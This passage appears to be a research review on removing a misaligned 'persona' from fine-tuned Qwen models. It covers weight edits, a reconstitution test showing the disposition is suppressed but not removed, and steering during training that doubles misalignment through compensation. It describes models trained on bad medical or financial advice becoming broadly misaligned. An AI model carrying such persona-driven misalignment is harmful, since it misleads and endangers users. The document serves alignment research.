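One edit was meant to remove a misaligned disposition while sparing the ability to portray bad characters. It lowered the misalignment margin by 0.23 and the margin for bad-character writing by 0.46, so it showed no sign of being selective. Another edit subtracted the persona part of the weight changes in three published misaligned models. That part made up only about 0.3% of each change. Fine-tuning had raised the misalignment margin by about 30 units in each model, and the subtraction lowered it by 0.03 to 0.15.

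The third edit came with a reconstitution test, which measures how easily the behaviour can be brought back. Nadaf made this edit to the original Qwen model, before any misalignment training. It stopped the attention-output and MLP-output matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30 from writing along the persona subspace. The test had two parts:

1. Add the persona direction to the activations at the same three layers in increasing doses, and find the smallest dose that raises the misalignment margin by at least 4 units. A dose of 0.15 means adding a vector 15% as long as a typical residual-stream vector at that layer.
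2. Extract the persona subspace again from the edited model, and check how much of it lies inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

The threshold was 0.15 both before and after the edit, although the edited model should have needed a larger dose if the edit had removed the disposition. The margin also rose about 21% faster with dose in the edited model. A random direction never reached the threshold. In the second part, about 97% of the newly extracted subspace lay inside the cleared one, and the leading directions before and after the edit had cosine similarities of almost 0.99.

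Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition without removing it. The test is a useful check on any claimed fix, but this result is weaker evidence about weight editing in general than it may seem. The edit changed what six matrices write, while the injection adds the signal directly to the residual stream. The layers that read the signal were mostly unchanged, so they should react at about the same dose. The faster rise could mean that layers 24 and 30 normally write against the injected signal and the edit stopped them, but nobody has tested this.

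The 97% figure measures how closely the old and new subspaces align, not how much of the signal's strength returned. They could align even if the signal had become much weaker. The edit changed only six of the model's 96 matrices of this kind, so the other 90 could have kept writing along the subspace. That would be independent rewriting, which requires no regrowth, self-repair or rerouting. Nadaf's edit was much narrower than the weight edit by Arditi's team, which covered every component that writes into the residual stream.

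All three edits also share a weakness. Nadaf found the persona subspace in the activations and used the same coordinates to edit the weights, which assumes that the directions that carry the trait are also the ones through which weight changes produce it. An earlier measurement suggested that the two sets of directions match only about as well as chance, though Nadaf can no longer trace that measurement to its raw data. The failures are therefore evidence only against this way of choosing an edit.

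Two better candidates remain untested. One is to edit a misaligned model along the eight output directions that fine-tuning actually used. Nadaf blocked these directions during training but never edited along them afterwards. The other is to calculate the gradient of the persona signal with respect to the weights, which shows which weight changes would raise or lower the signal. This needs only one backward pass per prompt.

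### Steering away from the persona during training

Training can also overcompensate for an attempt to suppress a persona, making the final model worse. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. In some runs, they subtracted a fixed vector from the activations throughout training to steer them away from the persona direction.

On average, 24.2% of answers were misaligned without steering, compared with 49.7% at the stronger of two steering strengths. Nadaf cites an earlier version with one training run per condition. The later version has three, and misalignment rose by 23 to 27 percentage points in each. Steering with random vectors of the same length produced misalignment rates between 15.5% and 19.4%, no higher than ordinary training, so the increase is specific to the persona direction.

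Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the subtraction by strengthening the persona. Suppose the training data are easiest to fit when later layers receive a signal of 6 along the persona direction, and let s be the signal the weights produce before any edit.

| Edit during training | Signal that later layers receive | s needed for later layers to receive 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | s | 6 |
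| Subtract 4 | s − 4 | 10 |
| Add 4 | s + 4 | 2 |
| Project out the direction | 0 | No value works |

When the researcher subtracts 4 during training, training can restore the useful signal of 6 by raising s to 10. If the subtraction then stops, later layers receive the full 10, and the model is more misaligned than if it had been trained without steering. Adding 4 along the persona vector during training has the opposite effect, because the weights need to supply only 2. Chen's team uses this to prevent unwanted traits.

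Under projection, later layers receive a component of 0 along the direction, whatever the weights produce. Raising s cannot lower the loss at that point, so training does not favor raising it. The model can still learn another route to misalignment, as it did around the penalty in *BLOCK-EM*, but projection does not create pressure to strengthen the original one.

The size of the increase fits this explanation. In one set of runs, misalignment was 24.0% without steering, 37.8% at half strength and 51.2% at full strength, so each step added about 14 points. But Drake and Eberstadt infer the compensation from the models' behavior. Measuring the persona signal in the finished models would test the explanation more directly, since the steered models should have a larger s.

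It is also unclear whether the choice between steering and projection fully explains why their results differ. Nadaf argues that it does, because Drake and Eberstadt also lowered misalignment by projecting out the persona in a model trained on bad medical advice. But they did that after training, in a 32-billion-parameter model. When they applied projection during training, they were training a low-rank adapter on insecure code.

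Drake and Eberstadt instead emphasise the training data. In their view, the persona is a shortcut for learning insecure code, so blocking it leads the model to learn the code task separately. With bad medical advice, the persona is part of a solution spread across many weight changes, and pressure against it leads the model to compensate. Nadaf's projection prevented misalignment from openly bad financial advice, which a rule based on the data alone doesn't easily explain. However, that experiment also used a low-rank adapter, and the model lost the trained behaviour.

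Researchers could separate the two explanations by projecting out the persona while training all the weights of the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same medical data. If misalignment fell, the subtraction probably caused the earlier increase. If it rose, suppressing the persona in this kind of training would be risky whether researchers subtracted it or projected it out.
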